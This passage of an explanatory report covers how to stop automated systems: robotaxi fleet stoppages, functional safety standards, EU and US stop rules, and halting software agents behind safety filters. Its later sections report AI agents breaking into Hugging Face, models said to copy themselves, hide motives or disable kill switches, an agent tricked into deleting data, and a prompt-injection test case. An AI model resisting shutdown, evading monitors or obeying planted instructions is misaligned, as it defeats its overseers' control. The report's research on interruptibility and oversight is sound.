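Then the traffic lights fail, and the cars start asking six times an hour. Now 4,800 requests arrive each hour and the backlog grows by 3,600 an hour, or 60 cars a minute. The growth slows down as the queue gets longer, because a waiting car doesn't send new requests. If S cars are standing still, the queue stops growing when the requests from the remaining cars match what the staff can answer:

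6 × (800 − S) = 1,200, so S = 600

Three quarters of the fleet is then stopped, and each request delays a car by half an hour. More than 500 cars would be stopped within about 20 minutes of the lights failing.

If each car makes six requests an hour, 40 staff can keep only 200 cars moving, whatever the size of the fleet. Sending out another 100 cars would increase the number stopped by 100. Answering every request promptly would take at least 160 staff, most of whom would have nothing to do on a normal day. Even after the lights came back and the cars returned to one request an hour each, the 40 staff would need about 50 minutes to clear the queue.

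Waymo told the March hearing that about 70 remote staff are on duty at any time for its entire fleet, according to CBS News. The fleet had more than 2,500 cars at the time of the outage. Sharing staff between cities helps when only one city has a problem, though cars in other cities may then wait longer for help.

The order in which staff answer requests also matters. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. A car stuck behind another can't move even if its request is answered first. Smith suspected, though he called it speculation, that a poor system for sorting requests could cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone.

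### When every detour is blocked

A fire engine can usually avoid one stopped car by taking another street. Suppose a city has 1,000 junctions, a fire engine can choose between two separate routes that each cross 20 of them, and a stopped robotaxi blocks a junction completely. If one junction is blocked, there is a 2% chance that it lies on the first route, and the second route is then still clear. If 100 junctions picked at random are blocked, there is an 88% chance that the first route is blocked and about a 77% chance that both are.

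In real stoppages the cars cluster, which leaves more of the city open but can block one place completely. Six Waymos blocked a junction near Fisherman's Wharf and seven blocked a road at Alamo Square, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company.

Alternative streets provide redundancy, but a fleet-wide stoppage can block several of them at once. This makes the stoppage a common cause failure, which the standards have methods for addressing.

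### The beta factor and dependent failure analysis

In IEC 61508, the beta factor (β) is the fraction of a component's dangerous failures that also disable its redundant partners. Part 6 of the standard has a scoring table for estimating it. Designers earn points for measures such as physical separation, different technologies and staff training, and the total gives a β of 0.5% to 5% for logic units, or 1% to 10% for sensors and valves.

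Suppose the pressure vessel from the earlier example had two complete trip chains, either of which could stop the flow. Each has one undetected dangerous failure per million hours (λ), and technicians test both once a year (T). If the chains fail independently, the probability that both have a hidden failure at time t is about (λt)². Its average over the year is (λT)² / 3, or 0.000026. With a β of 5%, the formula becomes

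PFDavg ≈ ((1 − β)λT)² / 3 + βλT / 2

The first term is 0.000023 and the second is 0.00022, for a total of about 0.00024. Shared failures account for nine tenths of that total, and the pair is nine times as likely to fail as it would be if all failures were independent.

ISO 26262 handles the same problem with a qualitative dependent failure analysis instead of a β. The analysis covers common cause failures and cascading failures, in which one part's failure makes another fail. Engineers look for anything that two supposedly independent parts share, such as a power supply, input data, software, a communication link or the surrounding conditions. For each, they must either show that it cannot make both parts fail or add a measure to prevent that.

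These questions would have been useful in San Francisco. The Waymos shared software and remote staff, and met the same dark traffic signals. The hotline was supposed to give the city a separate way to get a car moved, but according to SFCTA, Waymo said the surge in requests from the cars had also delayed its answers to first responders. One event therefore slowed both the normal way of moving a car and the fallback.

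### Why a fleet falls outside the analysis

Neither method is normally used to ask these questions about a fleet. An item in ISO 26262 belongs to one vehicle, and the dependent failure analysis compares parts within that item. Each of the other cars in the fleet has its own copy of the item, and the remote assistance centre is outside the vehicle. The beta factor applies to redundant channels of one safety function, whereas two robotaxis are not back-ups for each other.

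Nothing in the cars had broken. They waited for an answer, as Waymo had designed them to. The power cut placed a demand on all of them at once, which β doesn't account for because it covers only failures.

A failure rate for a single car also can't show whether cars stop together. Suppose each of 800 cars stops for half an hour once in 5,000 hours. If the stops are independent, an average of 0.08 cars are stopped at any moment. If the stops all have the same cause, each car's failure rate is unchanged, but all 800 cars stop together once in 5,000 hours.

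IEC 61508 lets a company treat its whole fleet as the equipment under control. Its process-industry version has a rule for combined hazards, such as several vessels venting to one flare, but ISO 26262 has no such rule for cars operating in the same city.

### Other stoppages in 2026

More than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, China, because of what police called a "system malfunction", as the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) reported on 1 April. Some stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides, and their passengers were afraid to get out. One passenger saw a message that staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came. Stopped cars also share recovery crews, so if ten crews each needed half an hour per car, the last of 100 cars would wait about five hours.

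Dozens of Waymo robotaxis got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco on 4 July, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Some ran out of battery and needed towing. A robotaxi that can wait safely for ten minutes may therefore become an obstacle after several hours. Barmann (2026) reports in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* that the mayor raised the matter with the state.

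Waymo had more warning before a storm in November. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* describes how the company tracked the storm, reduced its fleet and then paused the service as streets flooded. One car still blocked a flooded junction and another was disabled elsewhere, but running fewer cars limits how many can get stuck. This approach works for a forecast storm but not for a substation fire, which happens without warning.

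### What the regulators did

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) is responsible for road safety, and the CPUC regulates passenger service. After the outage, a CPUC judge asked Waymo about causes, numbers and remedies. Waymo answered that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the CPUC's rulemaking to address. San Francisco disagreed and asked both agencies to require emergency plans that grow with the size of the fleet, and exercises to test those plans.

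The CPUC has not yet taken that up. Its staff asked Waymo for more detail about operational disruptions and found the answer responsive. They approved a large expansion on 14 August in *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (CPUC, 2026). San Diego's transit agency had cited the December outage and objected that stalled cars could block its trolley tracks, but the staff replied that safe operation on public roads was a matter for the DMV. A proposed decision in the rulemaking, *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), has sections on airports, exemptions and permit reinstatement but none on stoppages. None of these documents contains a finding on why the cars stopped.

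California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) went further, announcing rules that require companies to answer first responders within 30 seconds and to direct their cars to leave an emergency area within two minutes of an official request. Companies must also report immobilised vehicles, and the department can limit the size of a fleet. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert.

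The two-minute rule sets a deadline for giving the instruction, but a car stuck behind another robotaxi can't follow that instruction. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* also requires companies to submit a safety case covering functional safety, AI safety and operational safety, among other subjects. Operational safety could include simultaneous stops, but the list doesn't mention them.

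Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* reports that Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, want additional permit requirements for fleets above a certain size. Cummings also wants backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Koopman's greater worry is an earthquake, when blocked streets would matter far more.

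### A shutdown analysis for the fleet

A shutdown analysis for a fleet could start with a limit on simultaneous stops, which would play the same role as the vessel's 12 bar. Suppose the city in the queue example tolerates 100 stationary cars. The fleet passes that number less than two minutes after the lights fail, which leaves less than two minutes to detect the surge and act. Waymo suspended service about 55 minutes after requests surged, though its surge probably built up more gradually than the one in the example. It has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals.

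The invented company would respond by taking cars off the road before the queue forms. It can operate 240 cars, with 200 moving and 40 getting an answer, so the other 560 have to park. Each of those needs enough battery to stay parked and a place away from emergency routes that it can reach without crossing another dark junction. A plan that relies on depots can fail in the same power cut, as Waymo's loss of power at its own facilities shows.

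The analysis also has to specify what a car does if nobody answers. The car could treat the junction as a four-way stop and cross, or wait a minute, then turn off and park. Smith says a car that just pauses in a live lane, where a human driver wouldn't, arguably doesn't qualify as level 4. He wants a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition.

Waymo's main remedy is to reduce how often its cars send requests to remote staff. It can now mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there cross dark signals with fewer requests. This could help a lot, because the 40 staff in the example can handle only about one and a half requests per car per hour. But it also removes some of the human checks. Even if none of the 7,000 crossings had led to an accident, that would rule out only accident rates above about one in 2,300 crossings, at 95% confidence, and remote staff had approved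 some of the crossings beforehand. The blackout marking is also a new shared input, so an error in it could affect every car in the region.

The company also needs a plan for restarting the cars. If all 560 parked cars set off while the signals were still dark, the queue would form again within minutes. The company would have to release them in groups small enough for its staff to support, and clear each jam from the front, starting with the streets that ambulances and fire engines need.

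## The stop requirement in European law

The stop requirement in the European Union's AI Act covers high-risk AI of every kind, from a safety component in a lift to software that ranks job applicants, whereas California's rules on stranded robotaxis cover one kind of machine. Under Article 14(4)(e), the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to intervene in it, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that lets it halt "in a safe state".

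A company that already has a shutdown analysis can reuse much of it for the stop requirement. The legal route depends on the product, and the EU changed the route for machinery in July 2026.

### Who must be able to stop what

The provider, which develops the AI system or sells it under its own name, must design it so that people can oversee it. These overseers work for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider can build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, notice abnormal behaviour, guard against over-reliance, interpret the output and override it. All of this applies "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider could argue that a particular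 system doesn't need a stop button.

Anyone nearby may press a machine's emergency stop button, but Article 14 provides for a stop only by the assigned overseers, not by bystanders or public authorities.

The clause refers to halting the AI system, which may not be the same as halting the machine. If an overseer shuts down the program that balances a humanoid robot, the AI halts and the robot falls over. For such a robot, the clause makes sense only if "safe state" describes the robot and its surroundings as well as the software. That reading also fits the article's purpose of reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

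### Four gaps in the clause

The AI Act does not define a safe state, and Article 14 sets no time limit, failure rate or conditions for restarting. A functional safety analysis has an entry for each:

| Question | What the analysis supplies |
|---|---|
| What is the safe state? | A specified condition of the equipment, and whether it lasts without power |
| How fast must the stop be? | The process safety time and the measured response time |
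| How reliable must it be? | A SIL or performance level, with a calculated failure rate |
| When may the system restart? | A reset requirement and a procedure for the reset |

The Act comes closest to a reliability requirement in Article 9, on risk management. The amended text, as marked up in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires testing against "probabilistic thresholds" the provider has set in advance, and the remaining risk must be acceptable. The article gives no figures, so a SIL could serve as the threshold for the stop circuit.

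These entries cover the equipment but not the overseer. In the pressure vessel example, the pressure takes 20 seconds to rise from the trip point to the design limit, and the valve takes 6 seconds to close. A person using a manual stop therefore has 14 seconds to notice the problem, decide and press the button. If the pressure rises twice as fast, they have 4 seconds.

The overseer also accounts for most of the failures. If operators miss one disturbance in ten, as in the earlier example, and the equipment fails in 0.44% of demands, the manual stop fails in about 10.4%. That is just outside the SIL 1 band, and a better valve would hardly change it. Article 14 describes oversight as particularly relevant to risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements. The overseer's stop, like the red button on a machine, therefore only supplements automatic protection.

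Functional safety is less useful for the software that ranks job applicants. Stopping the ranking is easy, but it does not reverse earlier rejections. The standards deal only with harm to people's health, so they provide no method for setting a time limit or failure rate for unfair rejections.

### Putting AI documents in an existing file

Many products that contain AI already need a technical file under another EU law. Article 8(2) of the AI Act lets a provider add the tests, reports and documentation required by the Act to that file instead of keeping a second one. This applies to products under the laws in Section A of the Act's Annex I, such as those on lifts, toys and medical devices. Article 9(10) lets the provider combine the Act's risk management process with the one required by the other law.

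This saves paperwork, but it does not make an old conclusion valid for a new system. The provider must still comply fully with both laws. Suppose a lift maker has a SIL 3 analysis of its brakes and adds an AI controller. The maker can put the evidence for both in one file, but it still has to show that the AI hasn't changed the speeds, loads or demand rate that the brake analysis is based on. An impact analysis under IEC 61508 would require the same evidence.

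EU law may later allow a stronger form of reuse. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, requires the European Commission to identify where a Section A product law protects people at least as well as the AI Act. The Commission can limit the corresponding AI Act duties in those cases. It must adopt these rules by 2 August 2027 and publish guidelines on Article 8(2) by 1 August 2027.

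### What the Omnibus changed for machinery

Machinery was also in Section A until the Omnibus moved it to Section B, where Articles 8 and 14 don't apply directly. Article 8(2) therefore no longer covers factory machines, whose makers have some of the most developed stop analyses.

The European Parliament wanted to move every product law out of Section A. The Council of the EU (2026) reported in an April negotiating document that no member government supported this, because it would largely exempt those sectors from the high-risk rules for the foreseeable future. The final law moved only machinery and requires the Commission to close the resulting gap. By 2 August 2028, new requirements for high-risk AI must apply through Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, which contains the regulation's health and safety requirements. The new requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such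 as risk management, human oversight, logs and incident reporting. The stop clause should therefore return in some form, but the Omnibus doesn't set its wording.

Manufacturers lose little in practice. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, published by EUROGIP, a French body on occupational risks, explains that in principle they won't need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act. With only one law to satisfy, they have less need for a rule on combining two files.

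The Omnibus also delayed the high-risk duties elsewhere. They now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for uses that the AI Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. According to the Omnibus, one unit sold before that date exempts later units of the same model. A lift maker could therefore keep selling an unchanged AI system without meeting Article 14, although retraining might count as a significant change.

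Many machines with AI will never be high-risk, because the AI must be a safety component or the machine itself, and the machine must also require third-party assessment. A summary from the European Parliament lists six categories of machinery that require this assessment. Two involve machine learning that performs safety functions and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The scope of these two categories is open to dispute, because a manufacturer might argue that a network that stops learning before delivery no longer evolves.

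### Stop rules already in the Machinery Regulation

Some of the stopping requirements in the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, are more specific than those in Article 14. The supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine may remotely stop it, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. The system must allow these actions only when the supervisor can see the machine and its working area, directly or through a device, and the protective devices are working. If the supervisory function is off, the machine must not operate.

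Such a machine must also perform its safety functions by itself, even while a supervisor is giving it orders. A remote-controlled machine must stop automatically if its driver loses control, if it detects a fault in a safety-related part, or if no validation signal arrives within a specified time. The watchdog in the Siemens humanoid cell triggered a similar stop after 192 milliseconds. The regulation lets the manufacturer set this time limit, but the manufacturer still needs a functional safety analysis to choose it.

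The regulation's rule on modifications is less demanding than IEC 61508's requirement for an impact analysis. A "substantial modification" is an unplanned change that creates a hazard or increases a risk and also requires certain physical or protective measures, such as a new guard that involves changing the safety control system. Suppose a factory retrains a network that detects people, and the new version misses more of them. The risk has increased, but if the factory fixes the problem by retraining the network again, the first retraining may not meet the definition. IEC 61508 would require an impact analysis before that first retraining.

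### Standards that are not ready

Most manufacturers will look to harmonised standards for the missing details. A product that meets these European standards is presumed to comply with the law once the EU has cited them in its Official Journal. Their preparation is late, so providers can't yet rely on a complete set for human oversight and risk management. The Omnibus gives this delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties.

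The Omnibus also does not settle whether those standards will refer to IEC 61508 or ISO 13849. The AI Act requires its standards to be consistent with those written for the product laws, but does not require them to cite those standards. A standard could therefore be consistent with ISO 13849 without addressing the performance level a manufacturer's stop needs.

The Omnibus requires the Commission to ask the European standards organisations for joint standards or other documents to help companies comply with the AI Act and product law together. It also lets manufacturers use standards written for the AI Act to show that they meet the Machinery Regulation's new AI requirements, until machinery has its own AI standards.

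### A parcel-sorting robot with a certified emergency stop

In an invented example, a robot arm sorts parcels in a warehouse. A neural network monitors the area through cameras and stops the arm when somebody comes near. The arm also has a conventional emergency stop that meets performance level d. Because the network performs a safety function, the machine is assumed to need third-party assessment and the AI is assumed to be high-risk.

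The new machinery requirements have to reflect the AI Act, so the manufacturer can use the Act's articles to plan its documents:

| Duty in the AI Act | Existing document | Still to write |
|---|---|---|
| Halt in a safe state (Article 14) | Emergency stop specification and stopping-time test | A check that stopping is safe whatever the AI is doing, such as holding a parcel overhead |
| Override the AI or decide not to use it (Article 14) | Description of operating modes | Instructions for running without the network, for example behind a locked gate |
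| Understand its limits and notice anomalies (Article 14) | Operating manual | The lighting, clothing and body positions covered by the tests, and signs of failure |
| Guard against over-reliance (Article 14) | None | Training for overseers |
| Identify and reduce risks (Article 9) | Machine risk assessment | An analysis of people the network misses when nothing is broken |
| Test against thresholds set in advance (Article 9) | Failure-rate calculation for the stop circuit | A permitted miss rate for the network, with test results |
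| Keep logs, monitor use and report serious incidents (Articles 19, 72 and 73) | Maintenance and proof-test records | A plan for recording missed people and false stops |

The emergency stop documents cover almost all of the stop clause but do little about the main hazard. If a person 2 metres from the arm walks towards it at 1.6 m/s while it swings towards them at 1.5 m/s, it reaches them in about 0.65 seconds. In the Cruise investigation, attentive drivers needed at least 1.1 seconds to react to an expected hazard, so an overseer would press the button too late.

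The failure rates show the same imbalance. If people approach the arm 5,000 times a year and the network misses one approach in 10,000, it misses someone once every two years on average. The stop circuit must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours, or about 114 years. Most of the remaining work is therefore on the network.

Assigning someone to watch the arm all day would also be a problem, because under the ergonomics section of the Machinery Regulation, which Certifico reproduces, designers should avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration.

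The existing reset procedure covers restarting the arm after an emergency stop, but not how to deal with an error by the network. If the network failed to detect someone because of their dark clothing, resetting the button returns control of the arm to the same network. The manufacturer needs to specify who investigates the failure and what they must establish before the arm runs again.

Using a light curtain instead of the network as the safety device, and leaving the AI to choose which parcel to pick up, would be both the cheapest legal route and the easiest to defend technically. The manufacturer could then reuse a conventional safety analysis. Since no machine learning would perform a safety function, the two machine-learning categories for compulsory third-party assessment would no longer apply, and the AI would not be high-risk unless another rule required such an assessment.

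### Seven binding requirements in forty instruments

Other jurisdictions have few stop requirements. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding stop requirements in seven. None fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when operation may resume.

The survey counts provisions and doesn't measure how well they work. Its forty instruments are not a random sample, so seven in forty is not an estimate for AI law worldwide. A binding requirement may also not apply yet, as is the case with the EU's. Because the survey covers only AI instruments, it leaves out general laws that a government can use to stop an AI system. One of Perez's examples is an export-control order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026.

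Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization provides for an "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services, whereas the EU clause concerns an individual AI system and the deployer's staff who oversee it.

The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful models to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Two members of the US House of Representatives introduced it on 23 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two other officials, could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system capable of catastrophic harm. Companies would also have to report incidents (Politico, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*,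 2026). Penalties could reach $20 million per violation (Washington Examiner, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*).

The bill was still a proposal in August, when its co-sponsor Ted Lieu called for Congress to pass it that year (CNBC, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). In early October, Perez wrote that Congress had not enacted a federal regime for stopping AI.

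### A working switch or the authority to use it

In engineering, a stop is a technical property with a response time and a failure rate, and a legal power to stop a machine has no effect if the brakes don't work. This concern is stronger for AI that might resist being stopped. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* warns that capable models can copy themselves elsewhere, hide their motives or disable the switch, and reports that models have already tried all three.

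Perez argues that stopping is an institutional practice. Somebody needs the authority to stop the system, evidence that justifies doing so, and access to people who understand that evidence. To show how a simple stop can go wrong, he describes an accident on an escalator near Boston in February 2026. A man fell and became trapped by his clothing, and riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked button. An employee then stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. Everyone present had the legal authority to press the button, but somebody also had to recognise the emergency and act.

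Anthropic's withdrawal of two of its models shows the opposite problem. The US government claimed the authority to bar foreign nationals from the models and ordered the company to do so. Anthropic had no technical means of separating its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Access returned in stages over the following weeks, after the company trained a filter to block a known way around its safeguards.

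Whether the technical or the legal and institutional side matters more depends partly on the kind of harm. Perez coded AI incidents in which a stop was possible but absent, and found that the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational and economic harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and agents. One likely reason is that physical harm can happen faster. The parcel robot can injure somebody in less than a second, so engineers have to decide in advance what will trigger the stop. A biased recruitment system does harm over weeks, so people have time to disagree about who may switch it off.

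Eide and Holt deal with this by separating the withdrawal of a robot's permissions from the physical stop. A collision, excessive force or a sudden exit from the authorised area immediately triggers the robot's transition to a safe condition, without anyone's approval. An extreme failure in a single tested ability, such as recognising people, reduces the robot's permissions instead. A care robot could then lose permission to lift patients while keeping enough control to set down the one it is holding.

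## Software agents, for which no safe state was ever defined

A software agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a file system, an email account or a payment service. The model proposes an action, a conventional program carries it out, and the model uses the result to propose the next one. Like the care robot stopped while holding a patient, an agent may lose its permissions while a payment or database change is half finished.

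The meaning of "stopped" is much less clear for an agent than for a pressure vessel, where it means that nothing flows in. Much of what an agent has started can continue after the agent itself is stopped. Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers, and somebody stops it at 3 p.m. One payment has left the company's account but hasn't reached the supplier. A report the agent scheduled will still go out at midnight, and two other agents it started are still working on a rented computer.

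### Four ways to stop an agent

A model's output does nothing until a program executes it. Perez therefore argues that operators can always impose a stop on the program, by revoking a password, closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model produces. But these measures leave things in different states:

| Measure | Is the resulting state safe? | Does it last? |
|---|---|---|
| End the process | Only if the agent has nothing half done and nothing running elsewhere | Until a person or an automatic service restarts it |
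| Withdraw its permissions | It prevents new harm through those accounts, but the agent can no longer finish or undo its work | Yes, though access already granted may take time to expire |
| Isolate it from the network | It protects outside systems from new commands, but jobs already running there continue | As long as the block holds |
| Reverse its effects | Yes for a deleted file with a backup, no for an email somebody has read | Yes, unless a leftover job repeats the action |

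The company needs to take several of these measures in the right order, as when shutting down a chemical reactor. It could first block new tasks, then finish or undo the open ones, cancel the scheduled jobs, withdraw the permissions and end the process. If the agent is doing serious harm, the company has to withdraw the permissions first. Somebody else then needs separate credentials to clean up, which the company has to arrange in advance.

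AI safety researchers increasingly use "interruptibility" in this wider sense. Operators must be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions, using controls that the agent can't tamper with. Whoever controls the environment the agent runs in is responsible for reversing its effects. These requirements go further than the "stop" button in the EU's AI Act, but they set no response time or failure rate.

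An agent is harder to stop completely when it runs as several copies. If 50 copies are running and a stop command has an independent 99% chance of reaching each one, there is a 39% chance that at least one keeps going. The people who notice the harm may also have no access to the process that causes it. In July 2026, Hugging Face stopped an intrusion into its systems but couldn't have ended the process behind it, because it didn't know the source. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents four days later.

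An agent may also stop for the wrong person. In a case Perez describes, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. A spurious trip in a process plant mainly interrupts production, but this shutdown destroyed data.

There is also little time to stop an agent. Perez cites a monitor by Dhodapkar and Pishori that detected 94.7% of an agent's violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. If an agent takes a step every two seconds, that is about seven seconds' warning. An automatic stop could act in that time, but a person who first has to read what the agent is doing probably couldn't.

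### A certificate that survives a change of model

The most developed attempt at a shutdown analysis for agents comes from two control engineers. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) puts a filter between the agent and its tools that blocks some actions in some situations. A certificate gives an upper bound on the probability that the agent causes irreversible harm during a task.

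They reduce the agent's situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it can write to a protected folder and whether somebody has confirmed the change. Each combination of facts is a state. The actions are types of tool call, plus HALT, which ends the task and hands control to a person. The analysis then makes four assumptions:

1. The current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state, so nothing else in the agent's history matters.
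2. Unsafe states are permanent.
3. HALT always leads from any state that isn't already unsafe to a safe state, which is also permanent.
4. The environment responds in the same way whichever model issued the command.

If engineers knew every probability, they could calculate the worst-case risk by working backwards from the end of the task. Let Vₜ(s) be the highest possible probability of harm from state s with t steps left. Then

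Vₜ(s) = max over permitted actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × Vₜ₋₁(s′)

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum covers every possible next state. For example, if the worst permitted action causes harm 1% of the time and otherwise changes nothing, ten steps carry a risk of 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%.

In practice, engineers have to estimate the probabilities from logs of earlier tasks. Baheri and Wei add a margin of error to each estimate:

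β = √[(2 / n) × ln((2^m − 2) × R / δ)]

Here n is the number of observations used, m the number of outcomes the action could have, R the number of state-action pairs with uncertain outcomes, and δ the accepted chance that any of the margins is too small. The calculation moves a probability of up to β/2 from the best outcomes to the worst.

Suppose an action has two possible outcomes, one of them harmful, and the logs contain 4,000 uses without harm. With R = 50 and δ = 5%, β is about 0.06, so the analysis still allows for harm in about 3% of uses. With too few logged uses, the analysis allows for any outcome on the engineers' list. The filter can therefore block a dangerous action that never appears in the logs, but only if the engineers have listed the harmful outcome. Leaving a possible outcome off the list invalidates the certificate.

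The certificate covers every model that acts through the filter, however it chooses its actions. A company can retrain or replace the model without repeating the analysis, as long as the environment, the interface, the permissions, the list of facts and the definition of harm stay the same.

### Zero unsafe outcomes in 1,050 tasks

Baheri and Wei first tested the method on a grid of 49 squares with a forbidden block in the middle, where they could calculate the true risk. From 12,000 logged runs, they built a filter with a certified risk of 0.072 per task, against a permitted maximum of 0.10. The true worst-case risk was 0.009, so the certified risk was valid but eight times the true figure. The drawback of this caution was that the filter blocked half of all state-action pairs. They repeated the process with 100 fresh datasets at each of two sizes, and the true risk never exceeded the certified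 risk.

The second environment was a simulated file system in which certain sequences of commands cause permanent damage. The logs recorded 4,000 tasks performed by a scripted agent that never took a dangerous route. A simpler filter that relied entirely on the logs certified zero risk and blocked nothing, and an adversarial agent then caused harm in every trial. Baheri and Wei's filter blocked four of 96 state-action pairs (4.2%), and the adversary caused no harm.

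They then put three small language models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family behind the same filter without rebuilding it. They tested each model at two settings, along with the scripted agent. Each of these seven setups attempted 150 tasks, 39 of which included a file with a hidden instruction to delete and send out the production logs. Without the filter, the share of unsafe tasks ranged from zero to 84.7%. With it, none of the 1,050 tasks ended in harm.

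At 95% confidence, that result puts the average rate of harm below 0.29%. A company running 10,000 tasks a day could still average up to 29 harmful ones. The certificate's bound on risk is much lower, but it is valid only if the certificate's assumptions hold.

The filter also raised the middle-sized model's success rate from 3.3% to 38.7%, because when the filter blocked a premature command, the model went back for the confirmation it had skipped. But the filter can't make a poor model competent. At one setting, the smallest model always started with a forbidden command and never completed a task. Even a permitted command can do damage that the certificate doesn't count, such as writing the wrong text to the right file.

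The first assumption, that history doesn't matter, is hard to verify. Baheri and Wei tested whether the previous state helped to predict the next one and found no sign that it did in either environment. When they removed the fact about confirmation, the test detected the problem in four of the seven cases it could check. They also calculate that if history shifts the probabilities by up to η, the certified risk over T steps can rise by Tη / 2. The file-system tasks had ten steps and a permitted risk of 0.05, so an η of 0.01 could use up all of the permitted risk. The test can't detect effects that small, because chance produced apparent differences of up to about 0.20.

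### Stopping halfway through a payment

The third assumption is that stopping is always both possible and safe, although Baheri and Wei describe it only as "stopping is always possible". Stopping can be unsafe even in a file system. If the agent has made a protected folder writable, the folder normally stays writable after HALT, and another program can then damage it.

Suppose an agent pays a supplier in two steps, first taking money from the company's account and then crediting the supplier. If it halts between the steps, the money has left the account but hasn't reached the supplier. The certificate counts this as a safe ending. If a payment interrupted this way causes a serious loss in 2% of cases, a model that always halts at that point has a risk of 0.02 per task, even if its certified risk is zero.

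The filter can itself cause such a stop. In the language-model experiment, a fourth consecutive forbidden proposal triggered HALT, and the rule does not check whether the agent is in the middle of an operation. An emergency stop for all agents has the same problem. If each payment task takes a minute and the money is in transit for two seconds of it, stopping 600 agents at once will interrupt about 20 payments in transit.

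If the agent halts after sending a payment request but before receiving the reply, the payment's state is unknown because the bank may or may not have processed the request. Sending the request again could pay the supplier twice.

A database migration can take much longer to make safe. Suppose an agent is moving 10 million customer records to a new table and deleting each old record as it goes. If it halts at 60%, the old table holds 4 million records and the new one holds 6 million. A program that reads only one table will miss some customers. Moving the 6 million records back at 10,000 a second takes ten minutes, so the system doesn't reach a safe state until ten minutes after HALT, and the customer service that depends on the records may have to stay offline until then.

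### What would make HALT safe again

The simplest remedy is to remove the dangerous halfway point. Many databases can treat a group of changes as one transaction and discard all of them if the group doesn't finish. For the migration, the agent could copy the records, leave the old table untouched, and switch to the new table only when the copy is complete. The agent could then halt at any time during the copying without losing any records.

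Payments between two banks are harder because no single database controls both accounts. A unique number on each request lets a bank recognise a repeat and avoid paying twice. If the second step fails, a separate program can refund the money taken in the first. HALT then resembles a robot's category 1 stop, which brings the machine to a controlled stop before cutting the power.

The refund program needs its own response time and failure rate. If it fails once in 1,000 attempts and a stranded payment causes a serious loss in 2% of cases, halting between the two steps carries a 2 in 100,000 risk of serious loss. If a person has to approve the refund, the response time includes the wait for approval, as it did for the robotaxis at dark traffic signals.

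Baheri and Wei's model could include all this. Engineers would add a fact for "payment in progress", make HALT lead from there to a recovery state, and count a failed recovery as harm. In the original scheme, a filter that permits only HALT always has a certified risk of zero. With these changes, that would still be true before the agent starts a payment but not halfway through one, so the filter would have to check that the refund program is available before permitting the first step. Kröger and Brettin use the same reasoning when they advise keeping automated cars off roads where the cars can't stop acceptably.

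### Do safety integrity levels transfer?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published frameworks that tie safeguards to how dangerous a model's capabilities are. These frameworks resemble safety integrity levels (SILs) in that greater danger leads to stricter requirements. The lack of a measured failure rate doesn't rule out the comparison, because a SIL for software has always meant that developers followed the methods prescribed for that level. AI developers could agree on prescribed methods too.

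But a capability level describes how much harm a model could do, which is closer to the severity score in a hazard analysis, while a SIL describes how reliably a particular protection has to work. Two plants that handle the same toxic gas can need different SILs because one has more frequent upsets or fewer other safeguards. According to Perez, none of the developers' frameworks provides for halting a model that is already running, so they don't specify the function a SIL would apply to.

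Agents also lack a stable failure rate. In the file-system experiment, the rate of harm without the filter ranged from zero to 84.7%, depending on the model. Baheri and Wei note that companies replace these models within months, so a measured rate would soon be out of date.

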